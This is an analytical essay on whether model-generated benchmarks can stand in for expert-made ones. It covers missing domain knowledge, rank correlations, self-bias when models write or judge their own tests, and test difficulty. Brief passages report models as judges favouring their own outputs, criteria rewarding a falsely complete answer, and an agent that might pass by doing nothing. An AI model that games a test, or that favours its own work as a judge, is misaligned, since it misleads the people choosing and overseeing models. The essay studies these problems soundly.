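Researchers use cognitive task analysis to capture knowledge that is harder to put into words. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes it as capturing decisions that an observer can't see directly. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* applies it to tests for surgeons. Interviewers take experts through an operation step by step and ask about errors they have made or seen, the most critical step and the hardest parts. The framework recommends interviewing typically more than 15 experts and allows three to six months for this stage alone. If generation depends on such interviews, it loses much of its cost advantage for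 a small test, although a team can reuse the interviews for any number of tasks.

Bercovich also has a rule that makes the answers depend less on unwritten knowledge. Reviewers of specialised tasks often object that the instructions leave something out, and the task's author replies that it's standard in the field. Bercovich wants the author to cite an authoritative source for it. If there isn't one, the agent had no fair way to know the rule either, and the author should put it in the task. A grader therefore shouldn't depend on something that only the clerk knows, but the clerk's experience is still valuable for choosing which cases to test.

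This leaves a weaker version of the second premise. Much of what a generator lacks is probably written down in places it can't access, such as private logs and training courses, and the rest takes time and money to collect.

### Plausible and average

In *DOLOMITES*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence of what experts add to a model's draft. They asked 266 professionals in 25 fields to describe writing tasks from their work, such as a physical therapist's plan of care. A model wrote examples of each task from web documents, and the professional who had described the task corrected them. About 85% of the drafts had the right structure, and most were probably or definitely correct, but many lacked depth and detail. In a sample of 100 corrected examples, the experts had added facts to 88 and changed facts in 65. The corrected examples were about 50% longer than the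 drafts on average.

*DOLOMITES* also says human oversight is important, but this refers to professionals using models as writing assistants. The corrections are better evidence about test-making. They show that the drafts usually looked acceptable and that people who knew the work still found a lot to add, although the models are now more than two years old.

Grading checklists had similar problems. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of long professional documents with eleven tasks. Experts spent over ten hours on the checklist for one task, summarising a legal case. The team then asked GPT-4o to write checklists for three of the tasks and examined the results by hand.

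| Task | Experts' items | GPT-4o's items | Subjective | Unsuitable or redundant | Too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case summary | 26 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Clinical note | 29 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Description of a molecule | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If no item had two faults, 31 of the 49 items were faulty. One item in the legal checklist was whether an expert had reviewed the summary, which nobody can tell from reading it. The chemistry checklist left out the molecule's conjugate acid and base, which the experts had included. The third premise predicts this kind of error, since "peer review" and "neutrality" would look reasonable on a checklist for almost any document. But the team compared its own checklists with those of a model from November 2024, given a short generic prompt and no example documents.

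The social workers reacted to their generated prompts in much the same way. One reported to Truong and colleagues having seen every situation in a classroom that year. But several noticed that the prompts written without the template often described a single incident, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. One worker would collect several observations and look for a pattern before asking a chatbot. Five of the six preferred the prompts written with the template, though each saw only five examples of each kind.

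AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), on the website of the engineer Hamel Husain, lists five situations in which generated data misleads:

- specialised documents, such as legal filings, whose quirks models often miss
- languages and dialects with little training data
- cases where nobody can check whether a sample is realistic
- high-stakes fields such as medicine and emergency response
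- groups of users whom models may misrepresent

The list is practical advice without measurements, but it suggests where to expect problems. A refund desk that serves customers in English is a safer case on most of the list's points.

One reply is that models have improved, and a current one may know more about refunds across payment companies than any single clerk. In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote exam questions on root-canal treatment, and experienced academics did worse than chance at telling them apart from their colleagues' questions. Generated tasks can also be unconventional. Reviewers for *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) judged 97.8% of its generated tasks correct and nearly 70% unlike those in established benchmarks.

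Neither result is much evidence about the refund desk. Root-canal treatment is close to the best case for a generator because dental schools teach it from textbooks. The academics were also judging who wrote the questions, not whether the set left anything out. And a task can differ from every benchmark without resembling real work.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better reason to doubt that knowledgeable models solve the problem. It asked models to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human verdict 54.6% of the time when it used grading criteria it had written itself, and 82.9% of the time when it used criteria written by people. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 60.4% to 82.5% with the human criteria. Writing more criteria didn't help the models tested for this, and Gemini 3 Flash did better with two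 randomly chosen human criteria than with its own full list.

In one pair, the user wants a program that converts "all the cases" of one database language into another. The human criteria require the answer to say that this is unrealistic. The model's criteria instead require full coverage and particular software libraries, so they favour an answer that falsely claims to cover every case over an honest partial solution.

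The human criterion here isn't a trade secret. The model could probably have explained why the request was impossible if asked, but it didn't use that knowledge when it wrote the criteria. A generator may likewise have seen every payment company's help pages and still write Dana's task without including a dispute.

The gap is probably exaggerated, because the team selected pairs that were hard to judge, including ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Stronger models have also appeared since. The third premise still holds for what models tend to write from a short prompt, but not for what they can write, since one good template changed the social-work prompts considerably.

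### Who would notice?

Bercovich says specialised-sounding work can fool a reviewer from outside the field. An earlier generation of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, which he now considers a mistake. Those reviewers had written tasks and knew how to tidy one up, but tidying doesn't fix a bad idea. He wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves.

Automatic measures can miss differences that matter to experts, too. The social workers strongly preferred the writing style of the prompts made with the template, but the style measure that Truong and colleagues used didn't reflect that preference.

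But experts don't catch every fault. Bercovich finds that people who know a field are good at spotting a task's faults but can seldom vouch for the whole task, because that also requires understanding how agents behave in tests. A refund clerk, for example, might not foresee that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, a study of medical exams, agreement between experts on the quality of questions was only 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so one expert's approval is a poor guide to another's opinion.

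Models can also catch some of each other's errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes generated office tasks that had already passed 17 checks, some of them by a judge from the same model family that wrote the tasks. A model from a different family then voted on whether each task had defects, and only about 42% survived. Some of the rejected tasks may have been fine, and the second model may have missed errors that both families make, but the filter shows that some faults can be found without an expert.

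Experts who review a draft may change only a small part of it. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts examined 32,274 grading criteria for office tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them. Even if each recommendation concerned a different criterion, that is only about 12% of the criteria. A team could estimate such a rate by checking a sample of the tasks.

Checking tasks for faults does not show which cases are missing. If none of a thousand refund tasks involves an open dispute, every task in the sample may be correct, and the reviewer has to think of disputes unprompted. An experienced clerk is more likely to do that than a programmer. But someone with last year's refund requests could also sort them by type and see that the test omits customers who disputed the charge with their bank. So the fourth premise, that only experts can detect missing cases, is wrong.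 A team without experts still needs real records for comparison, though, and a team that generated its domain from a one-line description usually has neither experts nor records.

### Hard to generate or impossible to generate

None of these studies shows that a model could never write what an expert writes. Ruan and colleagues say existing models can't "yet" match their experts' checklists, and plan to look for ways to generate such checklists automatically. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria, calls what experts contribute "irreplaceable" but gives their cost as the reason for automating the work. HealthBench, a medical benchmark the survey describes, needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria.

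There are signs that the gap can shrink. When Ruan and colleagues included the experts' checklist in the prompt for a lawyer's statement of facts, GPT-4o's score rose from 6.2 to 32.5 out of 100. The model could use the experts' knowledge to some extent, though 32.5 is still a poor score. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models without examples were bad at reproducing physicians' criteria. Showing them criteria from similar cases helped, and training them on human-written criteria helped most. Both methods still need experts to write the first examples, but they need fewer experts for each new task.

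*Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that writes criteria with any available model, so it should improve as models do. It scores each criterion mainly by how much more often strong models satisfy it than weak ones do. If every model refunds Dana's $36, a criterion about the open dispute scores zero, the same as a useless criterion. The method can also take an expert's answer as input, which might be the only way to include that criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for wrong answers that the criteria accept and adds the missing criteria, so it could find the dispute only if one of those answers involved it.

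Even a much better model will lack some information about a shop. Someone has to tell it which company handles the shop's payments, or that customers started using a new refund scam last week. Someone also has to decide whether the shop keeps 10% of the refund when a kettle arrived cracked. A generator can propose an answer, and the owner may well accept it. Until the owner does, a grader that enforces that answer measures how well an agent guesses what the generator chose.

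## Whether generated tests rank models as hand-made tests do

Most people who look at a benchmark want to choose between models, and a test with some faults can still rank them correctly. Suppose a model writes a hundred tasks for a shop's refund desk, and a few of the graders use the wrong refund amount. The shop may not mind if the test still ranks the best agent first.

People who build test generators usually defend their tests with rank agreement, which is how similarly two tests rank the same models. They pick a field that already has a hand-made test, generate a new test for it, and give both to the same models. If the rankings match, they argue that the generated test can replace the hand-made one.

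Comparing how generated and hand-made tests rank models takes little work, because nobody has to read the tasks. But the comparison is only possible in fields where experts have already built a test, and those fields have the least need for a generator. A team that generates a test for a new field has to assume that the agreement found in other fields holds there too.

### Two ways to measure agreement

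Most studies report one of two numbers, both of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation, r, uses the scores themselves. If model i scores xᵢ on the hand-made test and yᵢ on the generated one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

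ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose three agents score 80, 60 and 40 on the experts' refund tasks and 99, 98 and 60 on the generated ones. The order is the same, so Spearman's ρ is 1. But Pearson's r is only 0.88, because the generated test shrinks the gap between the first two agents from 20 points to 1.

Neither correlation depends on the overall level of the scores. If every agent scored exactly 20 points lower on the generated test than on the hand-made one, both correlations would be 1. A shop therefore can't use either to find out whether its agent gets 95% of refunds right.

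### YourBench's copy of MMLU

The best-known result of this kind comes from *YourBench* (2025), which presents an open-source tool for turning documents into test questions. The tool splits each document into passages and gives several models a passage and a summary of the whole document. The models write questions and answers and quote the text that supports each answer. A program then drops questions whose quotations don't match the source closely enough and merges near-duplicates.

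Twenty annotators checked 2,000 of the tool's questions and found about 85% clear and answerable from the source. Among the models that generated the questions, o3-mini had the highest rate, at 96%, but its questions were the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and its rate was 81%.

To compare the tool with human work, the team had it write new exams on seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Working from a few Wikipedia pages per subject, the tool wrote each exam in under five minutes and for less than $2. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 took both versions. When each model's scores were averaged over all seven subjects, the two versions had a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, however, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.38.

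*YourBench* attributes the low figures to variation and possible noise in single subjects, but the published scores suggest that the generator changed which subjects were hard, which lowers any correlation that mixes subjects. On the original exam, all eight models did better in social science than in virology, mostly by 30 points or more, but on the copy all eight did better in virology.

Within a subject, the models kept their order fairly well. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.81 for astronomy, 0.88 for social science, 0.92 for virology and 0.93 for world religions. The generated copy is therefore a decent guide to which model knows more virology, but a bad guide to whether a model knows more virology than social science. If the same holds for agents, a shop could use a generated test to choose an agent for refunds, but not to decide whether that agent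 is better at refunds or at tracing lost parcels.

The perfect 1.00 is also less reliable than it looks. The published averages put Qwen2.5 7B ahead of Qwen1 72B on the copy but behind it on the original, which would rule out a perfect match. Those averages seem to contain errors, because recalculating them from the subject scores puts the two models in the same order on both exams. But the recalculated gap on the copy is only 0.24 points, and Llama3 8B is ahead of Llama2 70B by only 0.39. Each average has a standard error of about one point, so a second copy with fresh questions could easily reverse the order of either pair.

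### Tests written from other documents

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared 13 models as question generators. They sampled 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that pair passages with human-written questions, and had the models write new questions about those passages. They also combined the questions from five of the models into one test. The table shows the agreement with the human questions for some of the generators.

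| Generator | Pearson, multiple choice | Spearman, multiple choice | Spearman, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The Pearson figures compare scores for each combination of model and dataset, while the Spearman figures compare the models' averages over all datasets. A high correlation is easier to get in the second comparison, as it was with the MMLU copy.

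The choice of generator matters a lot, and a stronger model isn't always a better generator. GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice ranking. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that it put too much detail in its questions, which helped the models find the answers. Its reputation wouldn't have predicted this, so a team would have to try out its generator first on a field that has a hand-made test.

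The combined test's rank agreement fell from 0.91 on multiple-choice questions to 0.61 on open-ended ones, although they say their findings hold for both. The open-ended questions are closer to what an agent does at a refund desk, because the models have to write their own answers.

The human questions were only partly human-made, which complicates the comparison. For all but one dataset, Llama-4-Maverick rewrote them to make sense without the passage, and the multiple-choice version needed invented wrong answers. Using other models for the rewriting made little difference, though.

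The pair also used gpt-oss-120b and free textbooks to generate questions in six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models' scores on the generated and original questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83, even though the pair hadn't matched the questions by topic. They read 120 of the generated questions and found 111 completely correct. They still say the method isn't yet suitable for testing the most capable models, which people most want to compare.

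The highest correlation with an expert test comes from a method that doesn't use a language model to write anything. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) describes a program that cuts off sentences from research papers just before a technical term. A model's score depends on how highly it ranks the missing term among all possible next words. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the missing word is "Replay".

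For comparison, the team made 281 similar items by hand from a textbook on deep learning. Across six small models, scores on the hand-made test had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with scores on the program's test and 0.91 with scores on a test written by Claude Sonnet 4. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.91 is wide, running from roughly 0.4 to 0.99.

The hand-made test also covers only artificial intelligence. In physics, biology and economics, Sharma and colleagues instead compared the program's test with one that Claude wrote. Claude based its questions on keywords the program supplied, so the two tests aren't independent, and no expert checked Claude's test.

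Another of their experiments is more convincing and doesn't need a hand-made test. They trained copies of one model on papers from different fields, then gave each copy the test on artificial intelligence. The copies trained on related fields, such as language processing, scored higher than those trained on unrelated fields, such as materials science. A team could do something similar for refunds by checking whether an agent's score rises after it receives the shop's manual.

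### Why agreement is easy to get

Nearly all these studies include models that differ widely in ability. On the MMLU copy, the weakest model scored about 43% and the strongest at least 70%. Almost any test can rank such models correctly, and the invented scores below show how much this can make a generated test look better than it is.

| Model | Hand-made test | Error | Generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
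| A | 20 | +3 | 23 |
| B | 40 | −2 | 38 |
| C | 60 | +2 | 62 |
| D | 80 | −3 | 77 |
| E | 70 | +3 | 73 |
| F | 71 | −2 | 69 |
| G | 72 | +2 | 74 |
| H | 73 | −3 | 70 |

The generated test's four errors are the same in each half of the table. Models A to D are 20 points apart, so an error of three points can't change their order, and ρ = 1. Models E to H lie within three points of one another. Their ranks on the generated test differ from the true ones by 2, 1, 1 and 2 places, so Σd² = 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0, which means the test can't be used to tell which of these four is better.

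Across all eight models, ρ is 0.88, which is strong agreement. But the test is no help in choosing among good agents, and a shop has probably already narrowed its shortlist to those. It is unlikely to be choosing between an agent that gets 20% of refunds right and one that gets 80%.

Errors of this size aren't unusual. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error on a 230-question test is three points. Separating a model at 70% from one at 71% with 95% confidence takes about 16,000 questions if their errors are unrelated, and fewer if they tend to miss the same questions. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, includes a general proof that when two benchmarks of equal size are large, the remaining disagreement between their rankings depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

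*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the correlation fell to 0.73 without two cases about American banks. One model dropped from second place to fifth, because the models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes had almost the same score.

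Agreement between tests is also low when every model does well on one of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found relatively weak correlations between other benchmarks and a chat test on which every model scored 90% to 95%.

The range of ability causes a second problem. A model that is good at one thing is usually good at others, so two tests can agree without measuring the same thing. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of well-known benchmarks, found one of its closest matches between IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Their agreement was 0.80 on Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Some pairs of mathematics benchmarks reached only 0.62. So even if a generated refund test ranks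 models the way the experts' test does, it may just measure general ability.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. An existing index that gives each model one overall score predicted the models' ranking on four other benchmarks with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Correcting for each model's general ability lowered the correlation to 0.37. None of the studies of generated tests above reports a corrected correlation, which would be a much better test of whether a generator has captured the field.

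A more useful study would report results for pairs of similar models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) calculates the probability that one model is really better than another, which distinguishes rankings the data support from those that could be due to chance. For pairs where a hand-made test gives a high probability that one agent is better, the study would report how often the generated test ranks the same agent higher. If the hand-made test can't separate two agents, a different order on the generated test isn't a fault.

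### What a synthetic retrieval test could rank

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied retrieval systems in a case where the differences are less obvious. Such a system searches a company's documents for passages that match a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. They used four document collections, two of them internal to a software company, and for each compared about 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o.

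In their first experiment, the researchers kept the language model the same and varied the search. One version gave the model a single passage, one gave it up to five, and two gave it up to ten. These versions mostly ranked in a similar order on the human and synthetic questions. The average τ was 0.84 when the researchers graded answers by one measure of shared wording, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to a reference answer.

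The second experiment kept the search the same and varied which of five language models wrote the answers. The synthetic and hand-made questions often produced rankings with little in common, and τ was negative for some collections and measures. The synthetic questions were therefore useful for adjusting the search but not for choosing the model, which is what most benchmarks are for.

van Elburg and colleagues think the questions themselves are part of the reason. In one collection, a person asked how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. GPT-4o asked which award an actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. Vague questions allow many kinds of answer, so the style of the language model matters more. The range of quality probably matters too. More passages generally gave better answers on both tests, so the search settings had a fairly obvious order.

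The evidence is thin in both experiments, because four search settings give only six pairs to compare and five models give only ten. The researchers deliberately chose a simple prompt and didn't filter the questions, so a better generator might have produced better results. The ranking of models also changed on a generated version of CondaQA, a hand-made reading test.

There is another possible reason for the disagreement. GPT-4o was one of the five models in the ranking, and it had written the questions.

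### When a model takes its own test

Self-bias is the advantage a model has on tests that it generated itself. A raw score can't show it, because the model's own test may simply be easier or harder than the hand-made one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, and compare the result on the two tests:

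self-bias = (own score ÷ reference average) on its own test − (own score ÷ reference average) on the hand-made test

Suppose agents A and B form the reference group, and each answers 80 of 100 refund questions correctly. With a correct answer key, both score 80, so the group average is 80 and A's relative score is 1.

Now suppose A writes the answer key and gets ten answers wrong. When A takes the test, it makes the same ten mistakes, which count as correct, so its score rises to 90. B answers eight of those ten questions correctly, but its answers count as wrong, so its score drops to 72, 18 points below A's, even though the two agents are equally good. The average is now 81, so A's relative score is 90/81 = 1.11 and its self-bias is 0.11.

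The example is close to what Yuan and colleagues measured. They had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and used the hand-made benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro for comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, that is an unearned gain of about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding. Either gain would put any of models E to H in first place.

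The team then tried to measure three possible causes separately:

- To measure the effect of style, each model reworded human questions and then answered them. The bias in mathematics was 0.021.
- To measure the effect of topic, o3-mini reworded each model's questions and supplied the answers, as a stand-in for human annotators. The bias was 0.025.
- To measure the effect of wrong answers, each model wrote an answer key for human questions. The bias was 0.092.

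Wrong answers in the key were also the main cause of self-bias in language understanding. Self-bias is therefore partly a problem of item validity, since a correct key would remove most of it. This also suggests that refund tasks are at risk of self-bias wherever the policy is unclear, because the generator sets the answer the grader expects and will probably give the same answer when it handles the customer.

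Some models did worse on generated tests than their scores on hand-made tests would suggest. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, which had inflated those models' scores on the hand-made tests. So when the two kinds of test disagree, the hand-made one may be wrong, and researchers who assume it is correct would then mistake its error for a flaw in the generated test.

Self-bias is also only a tendency, since GPT-5-nano beat Claude Opus 4.6 on Auto-ClawEval, which a Claude model wrote.

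### When the same model writes and judges

In the refund example, a program compares A's answers with a key. Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a model has to judge the replies, and often the same model wrote the tasks. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, tested this arrangement on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and each model ranked the translations of the texts it had written. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better.

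| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first, so someone choosing between Claude and GPT would pick whichever one they had asked to build and run the test.

Self-bias here is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it, so a negative number means it favours itself. It is 1.22 − (1.51 + 1.46)/2 = −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude. When the models only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, the figures were −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09.

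Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test and the bias from judging it compound. This is clear for Claude but less clear for Gemini and GPT. In a separate breakdown, where the models judged translations of human-written texts, the bias was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT and −0.30 for Claude. So for Gemini and GPT, the bias was no worse when they both wrote and judged the test than when they only judged. The breakdown may average over different languages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but judging seems to be the bigger problem for at least these two models.

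Part of the bias comes from the texts. Texts by the same model resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In Bemba and Aymara, Gemini got stuck repeating itself in 22% of its texts, GPT in 6%, and Claude in none. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

The study has only three models, and it judges each model's self-bias by treating the opinion of the other two as the truth. If Claude were the best translator and the others underrated it, part of its measured self-bias would be accurate judgment. The independent program reduces this worry for test writing, but not for judging.

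### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix questions from several generators. Yuan and colleagues also have the generators share their topic lists, reword one another's questions, and recheck their answer keys against the other models' answers.

The last step, which requires no hand-made test, gives some generators more weight than others. It starts with equal weights and averages each model's scores over all the tests. It then gives more weight to tests whose scores correlate well with that average, and repeats the process until the weights stop changing much. The next table shows how well the results agree with the hand-made benchmark, measured by Pearson's correlation.

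| Steps taken | Self-bias, mathematics | Agreement, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Agreement, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Three changes to the questions | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| The same, with tests mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| The same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across all settings, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and agreement rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), which is a small added expense for a test of this size.

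Most of the reduction in self-bias comes from mixing questions written by different models, partly because each model's own questions then make up less of the test. If seven models each write a seventh of the questions, a bias of 0.12 on a model's own share adds only about 0.017 to its result on the whole test, even if the questions are no better. The rise in agreement with the hand-made benchmarks is better evidence that the test improved.

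Adding generators reduced self-bias under equal mixing, from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. When the team kept the same generators but raised the number of questions per topic from 50 to 200, self-bias stayed at about 0.021.

For translation, Xu and colleagues generated four times as many texts as they needed and kept the most varied ones. With an independent program as judge, the bias went from −0.24 on the least varied texts to −0.17 on the most varied for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude. The filter doesn't correct a judge's preference for its own work, and when the models also did the judging, it made no significant difference for GPT.

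They also recommend writing tests in languages that the models know well, and report that self-bias on chat questions was close to zero in English and Korean. That is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's figure was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba. A shop whose customers write in English is probably safer from self-bias, unless GPT-4.1 builds the test.

Self-bias matters least when the models being ranked differ widely in ability. The same three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order, although GPT was biased towards one of them. So a strong model can rank weak ones fairly reliably, but the shop with a shortlist of similar agents is most at risk from self-bias. It should at least not let those agents write the tasks or judge the replies, and it should have someone check the answer key.

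Mixing generators also doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose seven models write the refund tasks together, and all of them mark it correct to send Dana her $36 while her bank is still deciding the dispute. If the same seven models then take the test, none gets an advantage over the others, so their self-bias is zero, but an eighth agent that correctly transfers Dana to a human colleague comes last.

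## Whether generated tests are hard enough

Even with a perfect answer key, a refund test can't help the shop choose between good agents if they all solve nearly every task. A generator may be unable to write harder tasks, because if a model can work out the answer while writing a task, other models of similar strength can probably work it out too.

### Remaking CondaQA and DROP

The most detailed evidence that generated tests are too easy comes from reading comprehension. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo remake two hand-written tests about Wikipedia passages. The first, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands negation. For example, in one passage a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could play the guitar afterwards. The second, DROP, requires counting,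 comparing or arithmetic.

Both tests also use altered copies to catch lucky guesses. CondaQA has three altered copies of each passage. One rewords the negation, one changes what it covers (so that the guitar burns too), and one removes it. A model passes only if it answers the question correctly for the original and all three copies. In DROP, the altered copies add a reasoning step to the question.

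GPT-4-Turbo did badly with the instructions the human writers had used, so the team wrote new prompts that split the task into small steps. The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the team kept the first one that passed a series of automatic checks. One member of the team then judged a sample by the original guidelines and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

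Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human-written material in pairs. They preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of pairs and the human-written one in 32.3%, and called the rest ties. For DROP questions, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. They clearly preferred the human-written material only for DROP's altered questions. They also judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones.

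Five models then took both versions. The DROP scores are F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | Full bundles, human | Full bundles, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
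| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions, although Llama barely improved on CondaQA. On full bundles, Llama was the main exception, dropping from first place to last, while Qwen's score fell by about a point.

The models ranked very differently on the human and generated versions of CondaQA. GPT-4o went from last to first, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.30. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. But on DROP the five models kept the same order. The change in order on CondaQA may also be partly chance, because the generated version had only 59 questions. That gives each score a standard error of about five points,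 and the models' scores were close together to begin with.

Gill and colleagues think the generated questions were easier mainly because GPT-4-Turbo followed the guidelines closely, while people interpreted them loosely and added flourishes. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. To test the shop's opened-box rule, a generator will probably write about a customer who opened the box, while a person might write about a customer whose nephew opened it at a birthday party, which tests the same rule but takes more working out. The researchers who compared the questions were judging how well each one followed the guidelines, so they had no reason to reward this added difficulty. The team also suspects that its prompts made the questions easier, because building each question from small, checked steps may leave the solver with small steps too.

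Generated questions may also be easier because they are more specific. Van Elburg and colleagues found them more specific in three of their four document collections, but in the fourth, the human-written questions were narrower and had answers that could be copied from the text.

### How large is the gap?

The DROP gap is probably much smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written questions in this comparison but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test, nearly the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. The comparison could only use questions for which a person had also written an altered version, and these were unusually hard. DROP's human writers also had to produce questions that an early reading model couldn't answer, a requirement GPT-4-Turbo didn't have when it generated its questions.

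CondaQA is better evidence, since o3-mini's 72.4% on the human questions matches its score on the full set they came from. But the team removed generated questions if fewer than two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer, and didn't do the same for the human questions, so some human questions may be hard because they are unclear. People score 91.9% on CondaQA, which suggests that unclear questions explain only part of the difficulty.

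The study is weak evidence about what a current generator can do when difficulty is the aim, because its generator dates from April 2024 and the team asked it for valid questions, not hard ones. AutoGym's office tasks at high settings were harder for Claude Opus 4.6 than the experts' tasks, even after repair. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library-catalogue tasks with model-written texts, still calls the study a "direct warning".

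### Writing a problem that the writer can't solve

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) address the same concern in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*. If a model writes a hard problem and gets the answer key by solving it, the problem is one the model can solve. Their method, CHASE, instead starts with an answer and then creates a problem that leads to it.

A model can write a mathematics problem that it often fails to solve, yet supply a correct answer key, by building the problem one step at a time. The generator starts with a school problem whose answer is, for example, that Jack has 4 pens. It adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, and asks how many Jill has. The new problem doesn't state the 4, so a solver has to work that out first. The next addition builds on Jill's 12 pens, and the chain can reach eight steps. The generator handles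 only one step at a time, and two other models check each step separately, but the solver gets the whole chain at once. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 66% of the time.

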